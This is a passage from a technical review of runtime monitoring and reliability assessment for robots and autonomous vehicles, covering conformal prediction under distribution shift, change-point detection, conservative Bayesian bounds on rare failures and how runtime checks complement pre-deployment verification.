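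The paper also improves the indirect variant. The original version divided the allowed failure probability among the time steps, so with an allowed probability of 5% and 200 steps, it could tolerate a shift of less than 0.025%. The new version divides each error by the typical error size at that step and calibrates only the largest ratio in each run. It therefore needs no more runs for a long forecast than for a short one, and can tolerate the same shift as the direct variant.

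### A box moved by one centimetre

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 flight with random noise added to its altitude. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. They aimed for 80% coverage and assumed a shift of 0.142. Allowing for that shift changed the direct variant's margin from the 1,601st smallest calibration error to the 1,885th. Only the wider margin reached 80% coverage.

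They then simulated a robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down. The box must not move too fast near the inspector. For the test runs, they moved the area where the box started by one centimetre in each of two directions. The estimated shift was 0.051 for the direct variant and 0.076 for the indirect ones, which exceeded the 80% target. The tests left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box, although a failed grasp is one of the most likely effects of moving the starting area.

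The estimates are more worrying than the coverage figures. With a target of 95%, a shift of 0.051 would have made the margin infinite, so the monitor could never have reported "satisfied" after a change of one centimetre.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of robots. Its logic can also express requirements about a communication network, such as that a drone can always pass a message quickly to another drone flying below 50 metres. In simulations with five, seven and ten drones, changing the swarm's reference speed from 6 during calibration to 5.9 in the tests produced estimated shifts of 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145. For the five-drone swarm, the ordinary direct method fell short of its 80% target.

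In another test, they compared three neural networks as predictors, with a target of 70%, an assumed shift of 0.217 and 100 test runs.

| Predictor | Coverage, direct variant | Coverage, indirect variants |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 78% | 100% |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 69% | 100% |
| Transformer | 87% | 100% |

The 69% is close enough to the 70% target for chance to explain the difference. At the old speed, the direct variant's margins would have covered about 92% of runs, so with the CNN a speed change of less than 2% lowered coverage by more than 20 percentage points. This drop shows that the correction was necessary. The margins that reached 100% in the last column are much wider than a 70% target requires, and the excess width leads to fewer verdicts.

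### Noticing that a rate has changed

A model-based monitor can instead check for the change and estimate the new value. The estimator in the wind-farm study by Zhao and colleagues does this slowly on its own, because it averages all the data since the start. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) added a method that detects sudden changes.

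As data accumulate, the estimator's interval narrows while the observed frequency stays within the range the engineers expected beforehand, but suddenly widens if the frequency leaves that range. Checking the interval's width takes almost no computation, so the robot can do it after every observation and start a fuller analysis only when the width increases.

For every possible time of the change, the fuller analysis calculates how well the data fit one frequency before that time and another after it. It then estimates when the change happened, derives a new starting range from the later data, and recalculates the estimates from that time on.

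In the tests, the expected range was 0.2 to 0.4 and the true probability started at 0.3.

| True probability | Analysis started at observation | Estimated time of change |
|---|---|---|
| rises to 0.7 at observation 500 | 690 | 504 |
| rises to 0.5 at observation 500 | 976 | 492 |
| rises to 0.4 at observation 500 | never | – |
| rises to 0.7 at observation 100 | 131 | 93 |
| rises to 0.7 at 500, returns to 0.3 at 600 | never | – |
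| rises gradually to 0.7 between 500 and 900 | 1,003 | 651 |

The delays come from averaging over all observations. After 500 observations at 0.3, the overall frequency passes 0.4 only after about 167 more at 0.7, or about 500 more at 0.5. A shorter change ends before the frequency has risen that far. If the new probability is 0.4, the overall frequency can pass 0.4 only by chance.

Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues made the method more sensitive in two ways. When it used only the latest 500 observations, it detected the rise to 0.4 at observation 924. With a narrower expected range, it detected the short change but missed the return to normal. With both settings, it gave four false alarms in a run where nothing changed.

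They also tried the method on a version of Gerasimou and colleagues' simulated vehicle, which must take at least 20 accurate measurements every ten metres. After 300 seconds, its active sensor slowed from six measurements per second to two. The method detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299. Model checking then showed that the vehicle no longer met its requirement and had to switch to another sensor configuration. The vehicle can also use the estimated time of the change to identify which stretch of water to survey again. For the 58 seconds before detection, it relied on a measurement rate that was too high.

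Some sensors take several measurements per second, but events such as cleaning attempts are much rarer. If the vehicle makes ten cleaning attempts per mission, a delay of 190 observations lasts 19 missions. Some of this delay is avoidable. The sequential test described earlier needed only about nine attempts on average to distinguish success rates of 70% and 30%, because it started with an empty record and was given the two rates to compare.

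Once the vehicle learns a new rate, the model checker can recompute every risk that depends on it, whereas a conformal monitor needs a new set of complete runs. But model checking cannot add a state that the engineers left out of the model.

### Who supplies the bound

The main weakness of a robust conformal monitor is that someone has to choose the largest shift it allows for. In their experiments, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues estimated this bound from 800 runs in the old conditions and 800 in the new ones. An engineer with 800 runs in the new conditions would not need the robust correction, because 19 of them are enough to calibrate a new margin with 95% coverage. The correction is most useful when there are no new runs, but then the shift cannot be estimated. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues describe their estimate as a way to validate the algorithms and say that in practice the bound can serve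 as a "tuning parameter". Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also write that the bound is often not known exactly beforehand.

An expert would also find it hard to guess how far the distribution of whole missions will shift. An oceanographer can say how strong the autumn currents will be, but not whether that shift will be 0.03 or 0.06. Ranges for a model's rates are easier to discuss because each rate describes something physical, such as how often a sensor delivers a reading. For priors, the wind-farm study suggests the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, or comparison with similar past cases. However, a set of ranges leaves out changes that nobody thought to list, which a bound on the total shift includes.

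The robot can only partly check the bound in service. If its sensors are accurate enough, it can compare the actual clearance with the guaranteed clearance after each mission and count how often the guarantee failed. If the bound is correct, at most about 5% of guarantees should fail. As in the sonar example, a sequential test needs about 130 to 160 missions on average to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. A high failure rate shows that the shift is larger than assumed or that the calibration runs were unrepresentative by chance. A low rate does not confirm the bound, because the conditions may have changed in ways that affect other requirements.

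Another option, adaptive conformal inference, needs no bound because it adjusts the monitor after every forecast. With a 5% target, each failed forecast moves the setting 19 times as far toward a wider margin as each successful one moves it back, so the long-run failure rate settles near 5%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) uses this method to set the threshold in failure monitors that keep learning after deployment, and notes that the long-run coverage holds under any shift.

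But this guarantee holds only on average over many forecasts. When the currents become stronger, the margin widens only after some forecasts have failed. Those failures may be acceptable for a robot that stacks boxes, but not for one that could break a mooring chain. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) argues for controlling the severity of violations as well as their frequency.

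### A test for both kinds of monitor

None of these studies compares the two approaches under changed conditions. Skurka and colleagues cite the robust conformal method but did not test it or change the conditions. A useful experiment would run both monitors on the same physical robot, with the same requirement and the same number of recorded runs. A laboratory robot arm would be suitable because cameras around it can record what really happened.

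One team would build an interval model without seeing the test conditions. Another would calibrate a robust conformal monitor with a predictor suited to random dynamics, and would have to choose the monitor's bound in advance. A third monitor should use the interval model for forecasts and conformal prediction for the margin.

The arm would then work under four conditions: the original setup, a slippery gripper that changes a single rate, a different mix of objects, and a fault for which the model has no state. Measuring an error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs per condition. At two minutes per run, the experiment would take about 100 hours. For each monitor, the researchers should report missed violations, false alarms, runs without a verdict, and recovery time after each change.

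The model should do better with the slippery gripper, because it has only one rate to re-estimate. The most informative condition is the fault that the model has no state for. If the interval monitor still missed fewer violations than the conformal monitor there, the main argument for relying on recorded runs would be much weaker. If the conformal monitor kept its stated coverage under all four conditions and still gave a verdict on most runs, few engineers would have reason to build a model for this purpose.

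## What can be said about a failure that has never happened

A robot can re-estimate a failure rate after conditions change only if it keeps observing that failure. The underwater vehicle observes many failed cleaning attempts, but it may never have broken a mooring chain. There is therefore the least data on the most serious failures, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can meaningfully estimate their probability.

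### The rule of three

Suppose the vehicle has worked for t hours without breaking a chain. If breakages occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of this clean record is e^(−λt). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the record would have had only a 5% chance, so e^(−λt) = 0.05 and

λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t.

By the rule of three, the upper limit after 3,000 hours without a failure is one failure per 1,000 hours. A vehicle that broke a chain that often would still get through 3,000 hours without breaking one about one time in twenty. Medical researchers use the same rule for complications that no patient has had yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's classic 1983 warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

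To show that it fails at most once per million hours, the vehicle would need to run for three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years of continuous work. A fleet of 100 would need about three and a half years, during which nobody could change the software. A single failure would raise the total to 4.7 million hours. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection by laser scanner, derives the same minimum for any test that assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. Meeting the requirement with fewer hours therefore takes information from outside the operating record.

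Aircraft have even stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the testing enough. For one program they examined, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

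### What the prior contributes

Bayesians reply that engineers know more than the failure record shows. Engineers may have proved part of the software correct or operated a similar vehicle for years, and a prior can express this knowledge. In the wind-farm study, the updated failure rate is (α + n)/(β + t), where n is the number of failures observed in t hours and the prior counts as α failures in β hours. If the vehicle has had no failures, n is zero and the numerator is α, which comes entirely from the prior.

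The following two priors have the same mean, 0.001 failures per hour:

| Prior counts as | Estimate after 100 failures in 10,000 h | Estimate after no failures in 10,000 h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 h | 0.0092 | 0.000091 |
| 0.1 failures in 100 h | 0.0099 | 0.0000099 |

The engineers agreed on the mean and saw the same record, but their estimates differ by a factor of nine when there are no failures, compared with 8% when there are 100.

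A flat prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, does not solve the problem, although it looks neutral. An engineer who uses one for the probability of failure per mission starts out 90% sure that the vehicle fails on more than one mission in ten. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that people often choose a complete prior because it is mathematically convenient, and so add assumptions that nobody has justified.

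### The worst prior that fits

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The engineer states only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 0.0001 per hour", instead of specifying a full prior. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

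Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.001 per hour. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at 0.0001, the edge of the range she named. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After t clean hours, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.9 × e^(−0.0001t)) / (0.1 × e^(−0.001t)) = 9 × e^(0.0009t).

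A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes ln(19/9)/0.0009, or about 830 clean hours, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If she had been only 10% sure at the start, she would need about 5,700 hours. The break-even point is an initial belief of about 56%, and an engineer who starts out 95% sure needs no clean hours at all. (The two kinds of confidence also differ in meaning. The rule of three limits how often a bad vehicle would produce such a record, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true.)

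Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Someone who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and someone who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

A single death greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles and 90% initial belief, the same formula gives about 190 million miles with no deaths. After one death, Zhao, Salako and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest physically possible death rate, at which a death would be very unlikely. The death is therefore strong evidence for the other 10%, which represents an unsafe car.

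The worst prior also depends on the question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how likely a program is to handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a flat prior, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough for a probability of 99%. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, about 47,000 are needed. The worst prior for this question may be too optimistic for another, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit.

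### Two bands and a floor

In the wind-farm study, Zhao and colleagues extend the method to events that occur at a rate per unit of time. Their partial-prior estimator supplied the damage and cleaning rates in the simulated mission. To use it, the engineer divides the possible rates into bands and gives the probability that the true rate lies in each. After t hours without the event, the estimator returns the lowest and highest expected rates that any prior matching those probabilities can produce.

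Take two bands, with probability θ that the rate is at most ε and 1 − θ that it is higher. The lower limit is always zero, because θ could sit at a rate of zero and the rest at rates so high that the clean record rules them out. For the upper limit, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest at a single higher rate, which has to balance two effects: a higher rate is worse, but it also makes the clean record less likely. The product of the two, λe^(−λt), is largest at λ = 1/t. With a simplification that can only raise the result, the upper limit becomes

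ε + ((1 − θ)/θ) × e^(εt − 1)/t

as long as t is below 1/ε, and ε/θ from then on. The table uses 90% belief that the rate is below 0.0001 per hour. Its third column leaves out the simplification, and the last gives the rule of three for comparison.

| Clean hours | Upper limit, closed form | Upper limit, exact | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00051 | 0.00049 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.000145 | 0.000139 | 0.003 |
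| 10,000 | 0.000111 | 0.000104 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.000111 | 0.0001004 | 0.00003 |

The closed form stops falling at 10,000 hours, when it reaches 0.0001/0.9. This floor is partly a result of the simplification. The exact limit, which for these numbers is 0.0001 + 0.0393/t, keeps falling but stays above 0.0001. The engineer said that the rate was probably below 0.0001, but not how far below, so the worst prior may put the whole 90% at 0.0001, the top of the lower band. More failure-free hours shift probability from the upper band to the lower one, but they can't shift it within the lower band because this prior has only one point there.

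After 100,000 hours, the result looks odd because a vehicle with a rate of 0.0001 would average ten failures in that time and have only one chance in 22,000 of having none. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit. The estimator still uses the implausible prior because nothing the engineer said excludes it. If she can also justify 50% belief that the rate is below 0.00001, the limit after 100,000 clean hours drops to about 0.000012. More clean hours cannot bring it below 0.00001, the top of the new lowest band. To get a limit of one in a million from this method, she must give some probability to rates below one in a million before the vehicle starts work.

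The estimator also bounds the expected rate, which is less reassuring than a 95% limit. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the worst prior still gives a nearly 4% probability that the rate is 0.0011, about eight times the reported limit. The theorem doesn't prove that the true rates lie within the estimated intervals, although Zhao and colleagues describe them that way. For the simulated mission, they chose a starting belief of about 88% that the damage rate was below one or two per 100 million units of time. Few operators could defend such a belief about a real vehicle.

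A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety once the robot moves to new conditions. In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, a car has driven the 69 million miles it needs in one city and then moves to a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more, and if she is 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is more than the car would need if it started from scratch, because in the second city the assessor relies only on the comparison between cities, not on her direct belief that the car is safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) includes a direct belief about the new conditions. In its example, 1,000 traffic situations without a failure in winter replace only about 120 in summer, even with 90% confidence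 that summer is no worse.

### Simulating the failure

Engineers can also make the failure happen in a simulator. Suppose the vehicle hits a chain only if its sonar, its backup sensor and its thruster control all fail on the same visit, and each fails independently on 1% of visits. The probability of a collision is then one in a million per visit.

Importance sampling makes the failure more common in simulation and then corrects for the change. If the engineer raises each probability from 1% to 50%, one run in eight ends in a collision. Each collision is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, so the estimated probability is still 1/8 × 0.000008, or one in a million. A thousand of these runs are about as precise as 143 million with the original probabilities. The method can go badly wrong if the engineer overlooks a route to failure, because the altered simulator may almost never take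 that route, and a single run that does can have an enormous weight. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) attributes the difficulty of designing importance sampling schemes to such outcomes.

Splitting, which SENTIL uses, needs a score for how close each state is to the failure. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls finding a good score a "highly non-trivial task". Distance is an obvious choice for a collision, but a fault that builds up unseen in the software may have no obvious score.

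Both techniques save computing time, but neither corrects errors in the model. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) defines a rare event as one with a low probability "according to a probability model". If each of the three devices fails independently on 2% of visits, the probability of a collision is eight in a million. If murky water disables all three on one visit in 10,000, the probability is at least 100 in a million, and simulations that assume independent failures will not reveal this, however many are run. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to redundant software, finding that neither experiments nor arguments justified the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

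### Near misses

A near miss is an event that almost becomes a failure, such as the vehicle passing within a metre of a chain. Near misses are much more common than collisions, and a monitor can record them. Engineers can also use them to check the simulator, because a simulator that predicts too few near misses probably predicts too few collisions.

Most of the evidence on how well near misses predict accidents comes from road traffic. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), researchers usually validate near-miss measures by their correlation with accident counts, but the ratio of accidents to near misses is hard to keep stable. A correlation may be enough to identify the more dangerous of two junctions, but not to convert 50 near misses into a probability of collision.

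Extreme value theory replaces the fixed ratio with a curve, which the engineer fits to the closest approaches and extends to the point of contact. Suppose the vehicle comes within a metre of a chain on 100 of 10,000 visits, crossing the one-metre line by 0.1 metres on average. If these overshoots follow an exponential curve, the probability of contact is e^(−10) on such a visit, and about one in two million on any visit. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of collisions, gives an upper bound of about one in 3,300.

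The extrapolation is fragile, however. With 100 near misses, the average of 0.1 metres is uncertain by about 20% either way. The probability of a collision per visit is one in 27 million if the average is 0.08 metres, and one in 420,000 if it is 0.12 metres. Fitting a different type of curve could change the estimate further. The method also covers only collisions that develop gradually. If a thruster jams at full power, the vehicle may hit a chain without any earlier near miss.

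*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that Anis and colleagues used this approach with recordings from self-driving cars to estimate short-term crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Such recordings are a promising source of data for robots too, because the machine's own sensors record every close approach.

Human interventions are a less reliable kind of near miss. Companies testing self-driving cars report "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes over in an emergency. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and drivers miss some dangerous moments. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, so the count can fall even if the danger does not. A falling count also doesn't rule out that the latest software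 update made the car worse.

An intervention also hides what would have happened without it, such as whether a vehicle that backed away from a chain would have hit it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers must then reconstruct the missing outcome, usually by simulation, which again depends on a model. They also show that a log with too little detail, such as one that does not distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, can make even a deliberately cautious analysis dangerously optimistic. Near misses are therefore better evidence that a risk has risen than of how large it is.

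### The prior or the robot

Critics hold that probability estimates for very rare failures reflect the assessor more than the machine. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that the strictest requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges that demonstrating very high reliability this way is hard. Even Salako and Muhammad concede that conservative inference can support such claims only with prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

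The two-band example supports the critics. After 100,000 clean hours, the exact limit is within half a percent of the figure the engineer wrote down before the first hour, so for a requirement of one in a million, the answer comes almost entirely from that figure. For more modest requirements, the record can matter more. The engineer who was only 10% sure at the start reached 95% confidence in a limit of 0.001 because of the vehicle's 5,700 clean hours.

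One response is to make claims about only a short period of operation at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new type of aircraft may eventually make 100 million flights or more, but might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. Regulators, however, need confidence only in the first six months of operation with a small fleet. Operating without a failure during that period strengthens the case for the next six months.

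Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the vehicle's software has no dangerous fault. After any period without failures, a worst-case calculation gives a probability of at least 97.4% that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures, and at least 92.6% for a period ten times as long. For an unlimited future, it guarantees only 90%. The first users still bear a risk for which there is little evidence. A single failure caused by the software would prove that it had a fault.

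The other reply is that the method at least makes the assumption visible. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that even a disappointing result is useful, because it lets engineers see the gap between the evidence and the claim, and what kind of evidence to look for next. A regulator can also challenge "90% sure that the rate is below 0.0001" more easily than a complete prior, such as a gamma distribution with α = 0.1. But the assumption may still be wrong. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on the history of similar systems that passed the same verification, using the share that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long service. For a new kind of robot, there may be too few such systems to estimate that share.

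## How checks during execution and before deployment divide the work

Engineers form most of their starting beliefs about a robot from proofs, simulations and trials before it enters service. Researchers disagree about how runtime monitoring relates to these earlier checks. Zhao, Robu and colleagues present it as extra protection after verification before the mission. Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, leave one of their drone's requirements entirely to a monitor. They consider it virtually impossible to verify a robot's software and its physical surroundings together.

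Before deployment, a model checker can examine every behavior that the model allows, including combinations of events that might take years to occur at sea. If it finds a fault, the engineers have weeks to redesign the robot. But the result does not cover anything the model leaves out. During execution, a monitor can check only the current execution (Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues, 2016, *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*), but according to Caldas and colleagues, it gives precise information about how the system actually behaves. When it finds a problem, the robot may have only seconds to react and can use only the responses that the engineers prepared in advance.

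### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A proof about a robot usually shows that the robot meets its requirement if certain assumptions hold. A monitor can check those assumptions while the robot is running.

Desai and colleagues did this for a simulated surveillance drone that visits a list of places in a city. It must visit them in order of priority, eventually reach all of them, plan valid routes, avoid obstacles, and stay close to its planned route. The first four requirements mostly concern the drone's decisions, which a model checker can examine. The last depends on motors, wind and the autopilot, for which they had no model.

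An assumption connects the two parts. Whenever the software orders the drone to fly to a point, the drone is assumed to stay inside an imaginary tube around the straight line to that point and to arrive within a time limit. The planner chooses only routes whose tubes contain no obstacles, so a drone that stays in its tubes cannot hit an obstacle. The model checker treats the assumption as true, and a monitor checks it in flight as a temporal-logic formula.

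Within minutes, the model checker found a serious fault in the software, which never checked the battery before takeoff. Simulations had missed this because the simulator always started with a full battery. Because the checker does not necessarily reach every state of the program, the method is weaker than a complete proof, and Desai and colleagues also call it "systematic testing".

The tube must be wide enough for normal flight but narrow enough to fit between buildings. Desai and colleagues fitted formulas for its radius and the time limit to more than 1,000 recorded flights. The radius came to roughly 0.6 metres plus a tenth of the distance, with small corrections for direction. They then tested the formulas on 50 flights around a figure eight, and two broke the assumption. With so few flights, the true share that break it could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%. When a flight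 breaks the assumption, the earlier result about obstacles no longer applies, so the monitor is a necessary part of the safety argument.

An assumption monitor can also warn earlier than one that checks the requirement itself, because a drone that leaves its tube has not yet hit anything. Desai and colleagues add a second margin by treating a falling robustness value as a reason to act before the drone reaches the edge of the tube.

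Aniculaesei and colleagues monitor an assumption about the surroundings. Their simulated delivery robot must never be moving when it collides with something, a requirement called passive safety. The robot starts to brake when an approaching obstacle comes within the distance

(robot's speed × braking time) + (obstacle's assumed top speed × braking time) + buffer.

The robot's behavior was verified under the assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second. For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes for 1.5 seconds, the required distance from an obstacle is then 2 metres: 1.5 for the robot's movement, 0.3 for the obstacle's and 0.2 as a buffer. If the obstacle moves at 0.4 metres per second, the two movements alone add up to 2.1 metres, and the robot may still be moving at the moment of contact. The monitor therefore compares observed speeds with the assumed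 maximum, and the robot brakes as soon as it observes a faster obstacle.

### Using the design model to look ahead

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, reuse the whole design model instead of a few assumptions. The model lists the order in which events may occur, in a notation called Communicating Sequential Processes. After each event, the monitor does two things:

1. It checks whether the model allows this event now. If not, it reports "rejected".
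2. If the event is allowed, it examines every continuation that the model still permits. It reports "satisfied" if all of them satisfy the requirement, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

This monitor can often decide sooner than the classical rule described earlier because it considers only the continuations in the model, rather than every imaginable one. "Rejected" means that the robot has departed from the model, so predictions based on it are no longer valid. It does not mean that the robot has violated its requirement.

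The test case is a rover that measures radiation at five points in a simulated nuclear waste store. If a reading is orange or red, the rover must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The table shows when the monitor reached its verdict and when the same conclusion would have been clear without prediction.

| Mission | Question | Verdict | Event at verdict | Event without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
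| normal | will the rover visit all points? | yes | 17 | 25 |
| normal | will it complete the mission? | yes | 25 | 25 |
| red reading | will it complete the mission? | no | 9 | 11 |
| red reading | does a hazard lead to an abort? | yes | 10 | 11 |
| orange reading | will it complete the mission? | no | 13 | 15 |

In another run, the rover ignored a red reading and continued. The monitor rejected the first illegal event but gave no advance warning, because the model does not include this behavior. The predictions are therefore useful for replanning a mission that is going as designed, but much less useful for anticipating a malfunction.

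The row about hazards and aborts is puzzling. If the model forces an abort after every hazardous reading, all of its runs meet this requirement, so by the paper's definition the verdict should be "satisfied" before the rover moves. A model checker could have established this at design time. For such a requirement, the useful check during execution is whether the rover still follows the model.

On the rover, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. On densely connected artificial models with 200 states, it took about 700 milliseconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation. Ferrando and colleagues attribute nearly all of this time to the prediction step. Checking events against the model took less than one millisecond.

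### One model before and during the mission

Neither of these methods gives a probability. Zhao, Robu and colleagues use a Markov chain to compute the probabilities of success and catastrophic failure before and during the mission. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a panel and turns its valves.

The chain has three layers. The top layer covers normal operation, such as searching for the panel. The middle layer contains unsafe states, such as poor visibility in muddy water, where the vehicle can recover or fail. The bottom layer contains the failures. Engineers can take the top layer from the planner's model and the other two from a conventional safety analysis.

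The framework uses precomputed formulas like those described earlier. Before the mission, the engineers insert estimates from earlier missions and decide whether to launch. During the mission, the vehicle inserts updated estimates into the formulas for its current state.

In the simulated test, the vehicle had completed 49 missions before the one under study. The check before launch put the probability of completing the next mission at 85.7% to 96.1%, and the probability of a catastrophic failure at 0.08% to 0.16%. During the mission, these ranges widened over roughly the first 100 steps, because a short record can easily differ from earlier estimates by chance. They then generally narrowed as more data arrived.

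The vehicle can respond to gradual changes, which a fixed assumption would not allow. If muddy water becomes more common, the risk rises step by step, and the vehicle can abort when the risk passes the limit. But if the engineers left out a type of failure, both the check before launch and the check during the mission miss it. The test could not reveal this problem because the simulated missions came from a chain with the same structure.

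Zhao, Robu and colleagues describe one sign that the vehicle may be wrong about its state: several estimates conflict with earlier data at the same time. This happens, for example, when the vehicle is in muddy water but its sensors fail to detect this, so it keeps searching at a speed meant for clear water and never finds the panel. They did not test how reliably this sign appears or how often it gives a false alarm.

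### Design faults and remaining uncertainty

Some problems should be caught before deployment rather than by the monitor during execution. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates robot software into a model for statistical model checking. In the case study, an assembly robot moves a block that may fall from its gripper. If the move fails, the robot must start a recovery routine within a time limit.

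The model checker estimated the probability of meeting this requirement at 0.499. The robot followed a behavior tree, a diagram that determines which action to run next. A Sequence node in the tree checked whether the block had fallen before starting the move but did not repeat the check, so the robot did not detect a block dropped on the way. Blocks fell half the time in the model, which explains the estimate of 0.499. Henkel and colleagues replaced the node with a ReactiveSequence, which repeats the check throughout the move, and the estimated probability rose to 1.

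The analysis took less than a second, and the repair changed one node. A monitor could have detected the missing recovery too, but only after a real robot had dropped a block, and it could not have repaired the tree. Detection might also have taken a long time. If blocks fall in only 1% of real moves, there is a 37% chance that the fault never shows in 100 moves. The engineers could expose the fault at once by making falls common in the model.

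The tool samples runs instead of examining all of them, so its estimate of 1 is not a proof. Henkel and colleagues used an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, for which the bound given earlier requires 18,445 runs. Even if all of them succeed, the rule of three allows a failure rate of about one in 6,100. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

After the repair, the remaining questions are how often blocks fall in real use, whether the robot's sensors detect each fall, and whether recovery starts in time on a busy computer. A monitor can measure these while the robot is in service. Faults in the robot's logic are easiest to find before deployment, while uncertain rates and conditions need checks during execution, so it makes sense to divide the work this way.

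### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm prevents damage only if the robot has a safe response. There are four common ones:

- **Stop.** This suits a delivery robot on a flat floor. It does not suit an airplane, or an underwater vehicle that would drift into a chain.
- **Slow down.** The robot keeps working and gains time to collect more readings.
- **Hand over to a simpler controller.** In the Simplex architecture, a capable but hard-to-verify controller runs the robot until a monitor switches to a baseline controller that engineers have verified.
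- **Replan.** The robot looks for another way to do the job, as the wind-farm vehicle does when it skips a chain.

Stopping and slowing down take effect quickly and are easy to verify, but the robot does less work. Replanning preserves more of the mission, but it takes time and relies on software that may have caused the problem. A robot can combine these responses, such as by stopping first and then replanning. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest either aborting the mission or restarting it with a repaired plan, but they don't specify the implementation.

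Handing over control works only while the simpler controller can still avoid the danger, so engineers have to work out in advance the last point at which a handover is safe. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe an earlier robot that computes this point from the shape of its surroundings. Its guarantee against collisions covers only stationary obstacles. Covering moving ones would require assuming a limit on their speed, and a monitor should check that assumption too.

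### Warning time and independence

The warning must come early enough to leave time to take a reading, compute a verdict and complete the response. In the delivery robot example, the robot must begin braking 2 metres from the obstacle. If the monitor needs 0.7 seconds for its verdict, as Ferrando and colleagues measured on their largest models, the robot and the obstacle move another 0.84 metres closer, so the monitor must start computing at 2.84 metres. If the camera can detect obstacles only up to 2.5 metres away, even a correct verdict comes too late. The robot then needs a faster monitor, a camera with a longer range or a lower speed.

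Ferrando and colleagues measure how early a warning comes by counting events, which does not answer this question. Two events may be several minutes apart when a rover crosses a building, or a few milliseconds apart when its software exchanges messages.

The monitor also needs to be independent of the planner. Suppose the planner overlooks a danger on 1% of missions and the monitor misses 5% of dangers. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.05% of missions. But suppose half of the planner's errors come from a dirty camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses the danger in all of those cases. Both then fail on a little over 0.5% of missions, about ten times as many.

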